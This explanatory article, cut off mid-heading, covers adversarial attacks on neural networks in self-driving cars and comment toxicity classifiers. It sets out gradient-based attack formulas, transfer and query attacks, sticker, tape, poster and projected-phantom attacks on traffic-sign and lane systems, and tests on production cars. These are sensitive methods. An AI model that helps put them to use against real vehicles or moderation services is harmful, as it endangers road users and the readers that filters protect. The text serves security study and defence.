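# Adversarial Examples in Self-Driving Cars and Text Classifiers: The Safety Risks and the Case for Explaining Them

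## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a neural network gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. The change, called a perturbation, may be a slight shift in the pixel values of a photograph, a sticker on a road sign or a misspelt word in a comment. Neural networks now identify road signs for cars and sort comments for websites, and errors in either can cause real-world harm.

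A few black and white stickers can be arranged on a stop sign to look like graffiti, and a driver will still read it as a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put such stickers on a real stop sign, and an image classifier labelled it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They had built the classifier themselves; it did not come from a car. Text classifiers can make similar mistakes. If a commenter calls another reader an "idiiot", people still recognise the insult, but a toxicity classifier, a model that labels comments as abusive or acceptable, may score the comment as harmless. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) demonstrated an attack on Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google and Jigsaw, using altered versions of phrases from the service's own website.

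The problem is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early work on such "evasion attacks" to 1988 and dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. Those filters were linear classifiers, which add up evidence word by word, so a spammer could get a message past them by padding it with words common in honest mail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". Their barely perceptible changes to photographs of various subjects caused AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label the pictures "ostrich". A group led by Battista Biggio independently developed a similar method that year. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a much faster attack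 and gave a simple argument for why it works.

### The formal definition

Write $x$ for the original input, $f$ for the classifier and $x' = x + \delta$ for the altered input, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the definition in its usual form. The altered input is an adversarial example if

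$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne f(x),$$

while a human would still give $x'$ the correct label. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the attacker's budget, and $p$ fixes how to measure distance. With $p = 2$ it is ordinary straight-line distance. With $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel, so that a budget of 0.01 lets the attacker move every pixel at once, each by at most 0.01. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong label, such as "speed limit 45". In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do.

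A computer can check only the two conditions in the formula, so researchers mostly assume the third, about the human, by keeping $\varepsilon$ small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes that the two inputs can look identical to the eye when the change is small enough. How large $\varepsilon$ may be is a matter of judgment. On images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and his co-authors allowed each pixel to change by a quarter of the range from black to white, reasoning that people could still read the digits without difficulty.

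Distance is also a poor measure of what a person notices. Stickers on a stop sign change some pixels a great deal, so the sign can fall outside any small $\varepsilon$, but people still don't mistake it for a speed limit sign. For physical objects and text, the definition therefore depends mostly on whether people would still give the same answer. A smaller problem is that the formula compares the new output with the old one, whereas Eykholt and colleagues compare it with the true label. The two definitions can disagree when the classifier got the original input wrong.

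### Why many small changes add up

A simple image classifier might only multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. It labels the image "stop sign" if the total is positive and something else if the total is negative. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels gives it 10,000 inputs. In this example, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and every pixel is shifted by 0.01 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than three of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file.

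Suppose the attacker raises each pixel whose weight is positive and lowers each pixel whose weight is negative. Each of the 10,000 products then grows by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the score grows by 1. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general formula for this growth as $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs.

If the signs of the shifts are random instead, roughly half push the total up and half push it down. The expected movement is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0001 = 0.01$. So the same amount of change per pixel has a hundredth of the effect. A picture that scored 0.6 falls to −0.4 when the attacker shifts every pixel against its weight, and almost certainly stays between 0.57 and 0.63 when the shifts are random. The gap is wider for larger pictures, because the aligned effect grows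 with $n$ and the random effect only with $\sqrt{n}$. With a million pixels and the same weights, aligned shifts would move the score by 100, and random shifts would typically move it by 0.1.

Trained networks also tolerate random noise better than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Their adversarial digits, with a distortion about one-sixteenth as large, reduced the accuracy of the networks they were designed to fool to zero. Ordinary testing can miss this problem because the distortions from bad weather or a dirty lens will rarely line up with the network's weights.

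Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough over short distances for the same arithmetic to apply. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more non-linearity along the attack direction than along random ones, and the explanation is still disputed.

### Two attacks that follow the gradient

The attacker can read the right direction off the weights in the toy classifier, but has to calculate it in a deep network. He does this using the loss, a number that is large when the network's output is far from the correct label. Training calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates the gradient with respect to the input, which gives one number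 per pixel. From that number he can see whether brightening the pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.

The fast gradient sign method uses this information once:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Discard the size of each gradient entry and keep its sign, +1 or −1.
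4. Move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its sign.
5. Clip any value that has left the valid range, which is 0 to 255 for an ordinary 8-bit image, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

In symbols, with $L$ for the loss, $\theta$ for the weights and $y$ for the correct label,

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

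The attacker can ignore the sizes because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Moving a less sensitive pixel less would not let another pixel move more, so the attacker changes every pixel by the full amount. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 was enough to change the label of a photograph. That is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. On handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, one of the networks that Goodfellow and his co-authors tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so checking for low confidence would not have caught the errors.

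One step has a weakness: the gradient describes the slope at the original image, and the slope changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

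where $t$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The symbol $\Pi$ is the projection that gives the method its name: after each step, any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value goes back to the limit. The name says "descent" although the attacker is climbing, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. For a targeted attack he does lower a loss, the one computed for the label he wants. A single step with $\alpha = \varepsilon$, starting from the original image, gives the fast gradient sign method again.

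Gradient ascent on the loss can end on a minor peak, so the attacker usually repeats it from several random points within the budget. Mądry and his co-authors tried 100,000 random starts for each of several images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values were tightly clustered. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, but grant that their search could have missed isolated higher peaks. If the attack fails, that is therefore good evidence, though not proof, that the model is resistant.

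### What the attacker knows, and transfer

Both methods need the gradient, which can't be computed without the weights. An attack made with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. NIST concedes that full knowledge is a very strong assumption but recommends studying these attacks to test models against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

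*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) distinguishes score-based attacks, where the model returns its confidence in each label, from decision-based attacks, where it returns only the label. With scores, the attacker can make small changes to the input and use the changes in confidence to estimate the gradient, which he cannot compute directly. With only labels, he has to search along the boundary between two answers. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which are easy to make against a public web service but much harder to make against the camera in a sealed car.

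The other route avoids most of the queries. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model for the same task, makes white-box adversarial examples against it, and tries them on the real target. An attack transfers when examples built against one model also fool another. Szegedy and his co-authors measured transfer between digit classifiers and found rates from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Examples built on one small network caused an error rate of 20.3% in another, while larger random noise caused no errors.

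Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested this on commercial services. They sent 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, trained a simple surrogate on the answers, and used it to build adversarial examples. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%. The rates were lower in the same paper's comparison of model types, where a deep network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples, depending on which model the researchers had used to build them. An attacker who trains a surrogate on his own data relies partly on luck, as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out, whereas one who trains it to imitate the target can improve his odds with more work.

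### When the perturbation is an object

So far the attacker has changed the image's pixel values directly. Someone who wants to mislead a passing car can alter only the sign. Eykholt and his co-authors list the difficulties this creates. The camera's distance and angle change continuously as the car approaches, as does the light. The attacker cannot control the background. The camera's sensor may not detect a very faint pattern, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour.

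Their method builds these conditions into the search. It looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\|M\cdot\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)\Big].$$

The mask $M$ confines the change to chosen patches of the sign, and the first term keeps the change small, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of that term. NPS is a penalty for colours the printer cannot match. The last term is the loss $J$ for the attacker's chosen label, $y^*$, averaged over many pictures $x_i$ of the sign. Some are photographs taken at different distances, angles and light levels, and others are generated by cropping and brightening. $T_i$ turns and scales the sticker along with the sign in each picture. Because one pattern has to work across all these pictures, the stickers are plainly visible, but they look like ordinary vandalism.

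Researchers disagreed from the start about whether such objects work outside the laboratory. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes the dispute. After the first printed attacks in 2016, another group argued that realistic changes of viewpoint defeat them. Two further groups then built more robust ones, and the sceptics replied that the stickered stop sign did not fool the best object detectors. A classifier like the one in the sticker experiment receives a picture already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector must first find the sign in the full scene. An attack on a detector must succeed across many candidate regions of different sizes.

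A car adds further stages, described here in simplified form. Sensors (cameras, and in some cars radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene. Detection turns each frame into a list of objects with labels and positions. Tracking links those objects from frame to frame and estimates their motion. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, braking and acceleration. Yan and Yin list published attacks on several of these tasks, including sign recognition, lidar perception, lane detection and the prediction of other vehicles' paths. A wrong label in one frame may have no effect on the car, since a tracker can discard a reading that the next frames contradict. An error changes what the car does only if it lasts long enough to reach planning and alters the path or speed chosen there.

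### When the input is words

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image can. A pixel can become 1% brighter, but no word is 1% of the way from "idiot" to "friend". The network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient still exists, but a small step along it usually produces numbers that don't correspond to any word. The attacker instead has to search for a good combination of whole edits, such as swapped letters or synonyms. Closeness also needs a different measure, such as the number of edits or the similarity in meaning. Changing one character can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a complete rewording can preserve it, so small edits preserve meaning less reliably than small pixel changes preserve what a photograph shows.

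A text classifier takes fewer steps than a self-driving car to get from input to action. Software first splits the comment into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A misspelling such as "idiiot" may break into fragments that rarely appeared in insults during training. The network converts the tokens into a representation, a list of numbers for the whole comment, and uses it to compute a score between 0 and 1. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) explains that a score of 0.7 from Perspective means about seven in ten readers would find the comment toxic. The site's operator sets a threshold and an action for comments that score above it, such as removing them or sending them to a moderator. In 2017, The New York Times planned to use Perspective as a first pass to flag abusive comments for its human moderators.

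With a threshold of 0.7, an edit that lowers a comment's score from 0.72 to 0.68 keeps the comment out of the queue. The classifier may score the comment only once, whereas the car's camera gets another frame a moment later.

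## Can an altered traffic sign fool a production car?

An altered traffic sign can fool a production car, but much less reliably than the early laboratory results suggest. In the best known of those results, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier took it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. To decide where the stickers should go, they first searched for changes across the whole face of the sign, with a penalty on the total amount of change. That penalty favours a few strong changes over many weak ones, so the changes gathered where the classifier was most sensitive. The researchers then repeated the search within those areas only.

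They photographed the stickered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. Their classifier, which was right on 91% of ordinary test images, classified it as "speed limit 45" every time. A second set of stickers, made to look like "LOVE" and "HATE" graffiti, worked from 10 of the 15 positions, and four of the five failures were at the closest distance. For a road test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame of the video. The first set of stickers worked in 84.8% of those frames. Similar stickers made for a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, worked in 87.5%.

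The attackers knew the classifier's weights and cropped every picture by hand to match the pictures used in the search, two advantages they would not have on the road. With looser, random cropping, the classifiers gave the attackers' chosen answer only about 70% and 60% of the time, although they still misclassified most of the remaining pictures in other ways. Eykholt and his co-authors expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames before acting, and 84.8% would be more than enough to win that vote. Recent production cars combine frames differently.

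An attacker may not need a road sign. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered company logos and blank discs so that a sign-recognition program would classify them as road signs. The program detected circles in the video and passed each one to a neural network. The network gives an ordinary logo a low-confidence label that changes from frame to frame, so the program can discard it. The altered versions consistently got the same label with high confidence. In drive-by tests at about 10 mph, the network gave the altered discs the attackers' chosen label in 95.24% of the frames where the program detected them. The figure for the altered logos was 56.60%. The team tested only two printed samples of each kind, again on their own program.

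### The first tests on cars as sold

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), from Harman International's automotive security unit, tested altered speed limit signs on a car whose software they could not inspect. At first they expected fewer than 5% of their designs to transfer to the car. Printing them all at full size would have been slow and expensive, so they filtered the designs first. They generated about 1,500 altered signs with their own classifiers, showed them on a television screen, photographed the screen from various angles and distances, and ran the photographs through a different classifier. About 100 designs fooled that classifier from more than 90% of the usable viewpoints. The team chose among these by eye, printed their selections and set them up around a test track in the Negev desert.

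About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's traffic sign recognition, the camera function that detects road signs and reports them to the driver or the car. The successful signs worked on almost every lap, at speeds from 30 to 70 km/h. Some signs froze the system for about a minute, which the team also counted as a success. The printed signs had already passed heavy selection, so the 40% doesn't measure how often an unselected sign would work. But an attacker can run the same selection and needs only one sign that works every time.

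McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) showed that a strip of black tape could make driver-assistance cameras misread a speed limit sign. The security company's researchers used the tape to lengthen the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph sign, and the cameras of two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, read the sign as 85. According to The Next Web's *Some Teslas have been tricked into speeding by tape* (2020), the cruise control accelerated towards 85 until the driver braked, though some coverage, including MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, reported that the cars gained the full 50 mph.

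The car sped up only if the driver double-tapped a lever to switch on the cruise control after the camera had misread the sign, the researchers told The Register (2020). They thought a driver would probably notice the acceleration and brake. In FenderBender's *Researchers Trick Tesla into Speeding*, McAfee's head of threat research says the company could not tell why the order of these steps mattered, because the system was proprietary.

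The camera was Mobileye's EyeQ3, which was in more than 40 million vehicles according to The Register, though McAfee tested it only in the Teslas. Fortune (2020) reports that Tesla stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016 and that Mobileye's latest camera did not show the same weakness. McAfee told both companies about the problem in the autumn of 2019, but neither had announced plans to fix the cars already on the road. The test shows that a misread sign can change a real car's speed. It is weaker evidence about neural networks in general, since lengthening the bar of a "3" also makes it look a little more like an "8" to a person.

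### Four recent models

Neither study could show how common the weakness was, because one tested a single car and the other tested two Teslas with the same camera. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They label the cars C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers, and say only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limits, and C2 recognises both, which gives five combinations of car and sign.

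The team tested three published designs for hiding attacks, which make a real sign go undetected. All three had already transferred between research models in physical tests. RP2 is a later version of the Eykholt stickers, aimed at detectors instead of classifiers. SIB dates from 2019 and FTE from 2022. The team made each design once with YOLO v5 as the surrogate model and once with Faster R-CNN. YOLO finds and labels objects in a single pass, whereas Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then labels them. Three designs, two surrogates and five pairings make 30 combinations, and the team drove past the sign three times for each.

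The original code was not public, so Wang and his co-authors had to rebuild the attacks. On the models used in the original papers, their version of RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original), FTE 98.7% (98.8%) and SIB 84.5% (60.5%). Flaws in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign on all three runs, and the other 28 never hid it. The two that worked were RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLO v5, both against C2 with the stop sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the papers mostly counted video frames and the car tests counted whole drives past a sign. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, and had fooled one unidentified commercial car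 in its original paper, but it failed in every test here.

The 6.67% is an average of very different results. On C2, two of the six stop-sign patterns worked every time, so someone who knew the car model and had the right pattern could have relied on it. On the other four pairings, none of the 24 patterns worked. Each combination was also tested in only three runs. A pattern that hid the sign 63% of the time would still fail all three runs about one time in twenty. It is unlikely that all 28 failed combinations were that unlucky, but the result for any single one is uncertain.

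Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. They added up all the sales of the five brands, including one they did not test, and assumed that every car a brand sells has the same recognition system as its one model on the shortlist. The estimate is better evidence that the tested cars were ordinary than of how many cars the findings apply to.

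### When one detection is enough

In testing, the team noticed that the cars did not simply display whatever the camera was detecting at that moment. A new speed limit appeared on the dashboard only as the car passed the sign, where the limit begins. On C2, a stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed it.

To test how long a detection lasted, Wang and his co-authors parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then removed the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 responded to the missing sign every time, and C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for three seconds at most. They call the longer-lasting effect spatial memorization. The car stores a detected sign and its position, and clears them only after passing that position.

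This makes hiding attacks harder, because the attack fails if the system stores the sign in memory even once during the approach. The same rule helps appearing attacks, which make the system detect a sign that is not there, since a single false detection is enough.

Both effects can be put into numbers. Let $d$ be the distance at which the system would normally first detect the sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the shortest sighting that gets a sign into memory. The car travels $vt$ metres in that time, so during the approach it has

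$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

chances to store the sign. Call the probability that the attack works during chance $j$ $f_j$. A hiding attack must work every time, so its probability of success is the product $f_1 f_2 \cdots f_m$. An appearing attack fails only if it fails every time, so it succeeds with probability $1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_m)$.

In practice, researchers measure an attack over fixed stretches of road, such as 0 to 5 metres and 5 to 10 metres, and record the share of frames in which it works. If there are $n$ equal stretches, each one contains $m/n$ chances. Using the measured rate $f_i$ for every chance in stretch $i$ gives the two measures in the paper, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

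$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

Suppose the car has one chance to detect a sign in each of five segments, and the attack works half the time in each. The usual averaging over frames would give a 50% success rate for either kind of attack. With memorization, a hiding attack has to work in all five segments, so it succeeds with probability $0.5^5$, or 3.1%. An appearing attack has to work in only one, so it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^5$, or 96.9%.

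Wang and colleagues used these formulas to reassess the published attacks. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, RP2 succeeded in 56.8% of frames but only an estimated 6.6% of approaches. The rates differ because RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The next table gives their transfer results alongside the car tests.

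| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Share of frames hidden, average of six research models | Estimate with memorization | Combinations that worked on cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

Appearing attacks succeed far more often than hiding attacks. When transferred, the appearing version of SIB succeeds an estimated 64.2% of the time, against 12.4% for the hiding version. Refinements to appearing attacks may also matter less than they seem to. One published improvement, which nests a close-range pattern inside a long-range one, raised the share of frames fooled by 22 percentage points but the estimated success per approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

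### How far to trust the formulas

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the segments are independent, and they are not. The camera records the same printed pattern in the same light a second later, so a pattern that fools the detector at 20 metres will probably fool it at 19. If the five segments in the example always succeeded or failed together, hiding and appearing would both succeed 50% of the time, and the gap of almost 94 points would vanish. Real approaches to a sign must fall somewhere between full independence and full dependence, but the paper does not measure where.

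If both attacks have the same success rate in each segment, appearing is always at least as easy as hiding. This doesn't depend on the segments being independent, which affects only the size of the difference. Hiding has to work in every segment, so it can't be more likely than success in the worst one. Since appearing has to work in only one segment, its chance of success is at least as high as in the best one.

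The estimates are also sensitive to $t$, which only the manufacturers know. The shortest display in the experiments lasted one second, so $t$ could be one second or much less. Wang and his co-authors average over values from 0.05 to 1 second. At 0.05 seconds, a car doing 25 mph gets more than 50 chances to recognise the sign in the last 30 metres, and any attack short of perfect almost certainly fails. But frames 0.05 seconds apart are nearly identical, so treating them as separate chances is least believable at this end of the range.

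Speed matters for the same reason. The car tests took place in a rooftop car park at its 5 mph speed limit. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at that speed, and 2.7 seconds at 25 mph. With $t$ at one second and a 50% success rate per chance, the formula gives a hiding attack about a 0.01% chance of success at 5 mph and 16% at 25 mph. If memorization works as the paper describes, the slow tests gave the cars far more chances to detect the sign than they would get on a normal road, and the 6.67% could understate the risk.

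### Does memorization explain the failures?

Wang and colleagues suggest memorization as "one potential major factor" in the low success rate, but their stop sign results don't fit this explanation well. C1 did not memorize stop signs, so it should have been the easiest car to fool, yet it detected the sign on every run against all six patterns. C2 did memorize them, and it was the only car that missed any. Two patterns hid the sign from C2 on every run, so they must have prevented detection for the whole approach, and memorization could not help because C2 had no detection to store.

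Part of the explanation could still be right. In the car tests, a stop sign counted as detected if the display showed it before the car passed, so a brief detection may have been enough to defeat an attack on C1 too, without any memorization. C3 and C4, which resisted every attack on speed limit signs, did memorize those signs. But they would also have resisted if the patterns had never fooled their detectors at any distance.

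That second possibility, poor transfer, seems to me the likelier main reason — or at least the one that the stop-sign results leave standing.

Most of these cars probably used networks so different from YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN that patterns built on those two had little effect. If so, memorization would matter mainly for patterns that work some of the time. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would need the frame-by-frame output of the cars' detectors, which the manufacturers do not release.

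For the same reason, nobody outside the manufacturer can say why C2 missed stop signs that C1 detected, or why C2 had no trouble with altered speed limit signs. Wang and colleagues offer some guesses, including that the maker had tuned the system to avoid false alarms or was still using an older model. They reported the weakness to the company.

The tests all took place on sunny afternoons and used only hiding attacks. Morgulis and McAfee instead made cars read one speed limit as another. Memorization could help or hinder that kind of attack, depending on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If it does, the attacker has to fool the camera in the last stretch before the sign. If it doesn't, the car keeps the first reading it stored. The tests also did not cover signs with written text that a vision-language model might read as a command.

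### Signs that only the car detects

If the analysis of memorization is right, appearing attacks should work better on real cars than hiding attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence so far. Its method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that look like street art or advertising but that recognition systems classify as road signs.

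The attacker starts with a written description of a sign and replaces the parts that people rely on, for example by asking for a ghost where the word "STOP" would be. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, turns random noise into a picture that fits the description. The software then places the picture in a road scene, varies its angle and size, and runs YOLO v5 on it. Earlier attacks would now adjust the pixels. DiffSign adjusts the noise that the generator started from, along with one of the generator's other inputs, so that each new attempt is still a coherent picture. It repeats this to reduce

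$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d,$$

where $L_d$ is large when the detector is not confident that it has found the target sign, and $L_s$ is large when the picture strays from the altered description. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Without $L_d$, the success rate for stop signs in digital tests fell to 0.9%, so the generator's own pictures were not enough. Without $L_s$ the attack still worked, but the word "STOP" tended to creep back in.

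The method exploits a difference in how people and detectors recognise signs. When the team removed the text from generated stop signs, only 19% of people still recognised them, but the detector still found a stop sign in 82% of the images. Removing the shape or the colour reduced detection more. The attacks worked in 83.3% of frames overall when printed as 60 cm posters and filmed outdoors. The stop-sign version worked least often at night, in 47.8% of frames.

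Ma and his co-authors then tried the posters on two commercial cars from leading brands. They tried to make one car detect a 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. They drove past the poster ten times in each scenario, moving the car away after every run so that a stored sign could not affect the next run. The fake sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

The contrast with 6.67% does not show how much memorization matters, because the DiffSign posters also transferred much better than the older patterns. On six research detectors that were not used to make the posters, the stop-sign version worked in about 90% of frames. Attacks that good would succeed on most cars with or without memorization. The test also covered only two cars and two types of sign. The pictures fooled some people too. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the generated picture contained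 a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, and only 41% thought it was something they might come across in daily life.

A car may also display a sign without braking for it. In a driving simulator, DiffSign made the car stop in all ten trials, while three earlier appearing attacks never did. The simulated car detected SIB, one of the three, only at short range, too late to affect its decision. SysAA would count such a late detection as a success, so it can overstate the danger of an appearing attack. On the two real cars, the researchers recorded what the display showed but not whether the car slowed down. Of the tests on real cars described here, only McAfee's recorded a change in speed.

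## What else can mislead a car's perception?

Besides reading signs, a car has to find its lane, notice obstacles and judge how far away they are. Researchers have attacked all of these tasks in two ways. Some put something misleading in the scene, such as a sticker on the road, which the sensor records accurately but the software misinterprets. Others interfere with the sensor, so the software receives faulty data. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving*, divide such interference into jamming, which degrades the data or cuts it off, and spoofing, which inserts false data.

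The distinction affects which repairs can work. Retraining might teach a network to ignore a sticker, but it can't recover a traffic cone that the camera never recorded. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, also survey attacks that poison a network's training data or steal the model. Nearly all the attacks below require neither, because they target a finished car through its sensors.

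### False lane markings

A lane-keeping system finds the lane lines in the camera picture, works out a path between them and steers along it. A false line can therefore change where the car steers. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that stickers on the road led a Tesla into the oncoming lane while Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, was steering.

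According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, the researchers had root access to the Autopilot computer (full control of its software) and used an optimisation algorithm to design adversarial examples for the automatic wipers and lane recognition. In one test in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, they added three tiny squares to a camera image, and the vision software reported a lane with high confidence. Root access helps an attacker design such marks, but the finished stickers only have to be in the camera's view.

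In a statement quoted in The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*, Tesla replied that the researchers had altered the physical environment around the car. That is true, but an attacker would do the same. The Drive adds that the driver still has to step in when Autopilot makes a mistake.

The driver may have little time to react. In *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) made a lane-keeping system steer the car out of its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds, in which a car at 60 mph travels about 35 metres. They used a "dirty road patch", a printed pattern that looks like dirt on the road surface. Designing one is harder than designing a sticker for a sign, because once the car starts to drift, its camera sees the patch from positions that pictures from a normal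 drive don't show. The attacker has to calculate how the car would steer after each frame and what the camera would see from there.

Sato's group tested the idea more fully in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), using 80 scenarios from recordings of real drives and a lane-centring system already in use on the road. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on car perception, lists the system as OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The patch caused a collision every time in the scenarios chosen to test safety, even with automatic emergency braking. However, those tests ran the driving software on a simulated road or fed a recorded attack into a real vehicle, so they are strong evidence about the software but weaker evidence about a patch on an actual road. Keen Lab used a real Tesla and real stickers, but its test does not show how often the attack would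 work.

Other researchers have altered the camera image inside the car instead of objects on the road. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues attacked two networks that choose a steering direction from a camera image. On one network, every attack succeeded with a straight-line distance of 0.82 between the original and altered images. Spread evenly over the roughly 49,000 colour values in each image, that distance changes each value by less than one of its 256 levels. Attacks on the second network needed a distance of 121, which on the same scale would change each value by more than half its range. A person would easily notice such a large change, so the two figures may be on different scales.

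The team also attacked a network that predicts the exact steering angle. The squared error grew by up to 69 times, but the errors had been tiny to begin with. In the paper's illustrated example, the predicted angle moved by two degrees.

This attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's weights and already controls some of the car's electronics. Someone with that much access may have simpler options. After breaking into Autopilot, Keen Lab steered the Tesla with a wireless gamepad.

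### Phantoms

An attacker can also show the car a picture of something that is not there. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues call such pictures phantoms. They tested phantoms on two advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), the Mobileye 630 and the Tesla Model X with two generations of hardware. Both systems mistook a flat, briefly shown image for a real object. When the researchers hid a road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard, the Tesla's Autopilot suddenly stopped the car. An earlier version, also called *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), reports phantoms that made a car brake or steer into the oncoming lane.

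Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) reports that an image shown for 0.42 seconds is enough to fool the Tesla reliably, and one shown for an eighth of a second is enough for the Mobileye device. At 25 mph, a car travels less than five metres in 0.42 seconds. A driver could easily miss the image or take it for a fault in the billboard, and nobody would find a sticker afterwards. Cars that store a sign after a single detection could be especially easy to fool this way.

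An attacker can create a phantom, which is a projected picture, without a gradient or a surrogate model. If the picture shows a pedestrian, the network correctly recognises one, but it mistakes the picture for a solid body, which a person standing on the same road would rarely do. More training on ordinary photographs is therefore unlikely to help much, but measuring depth could.

### Stripes that change the distance

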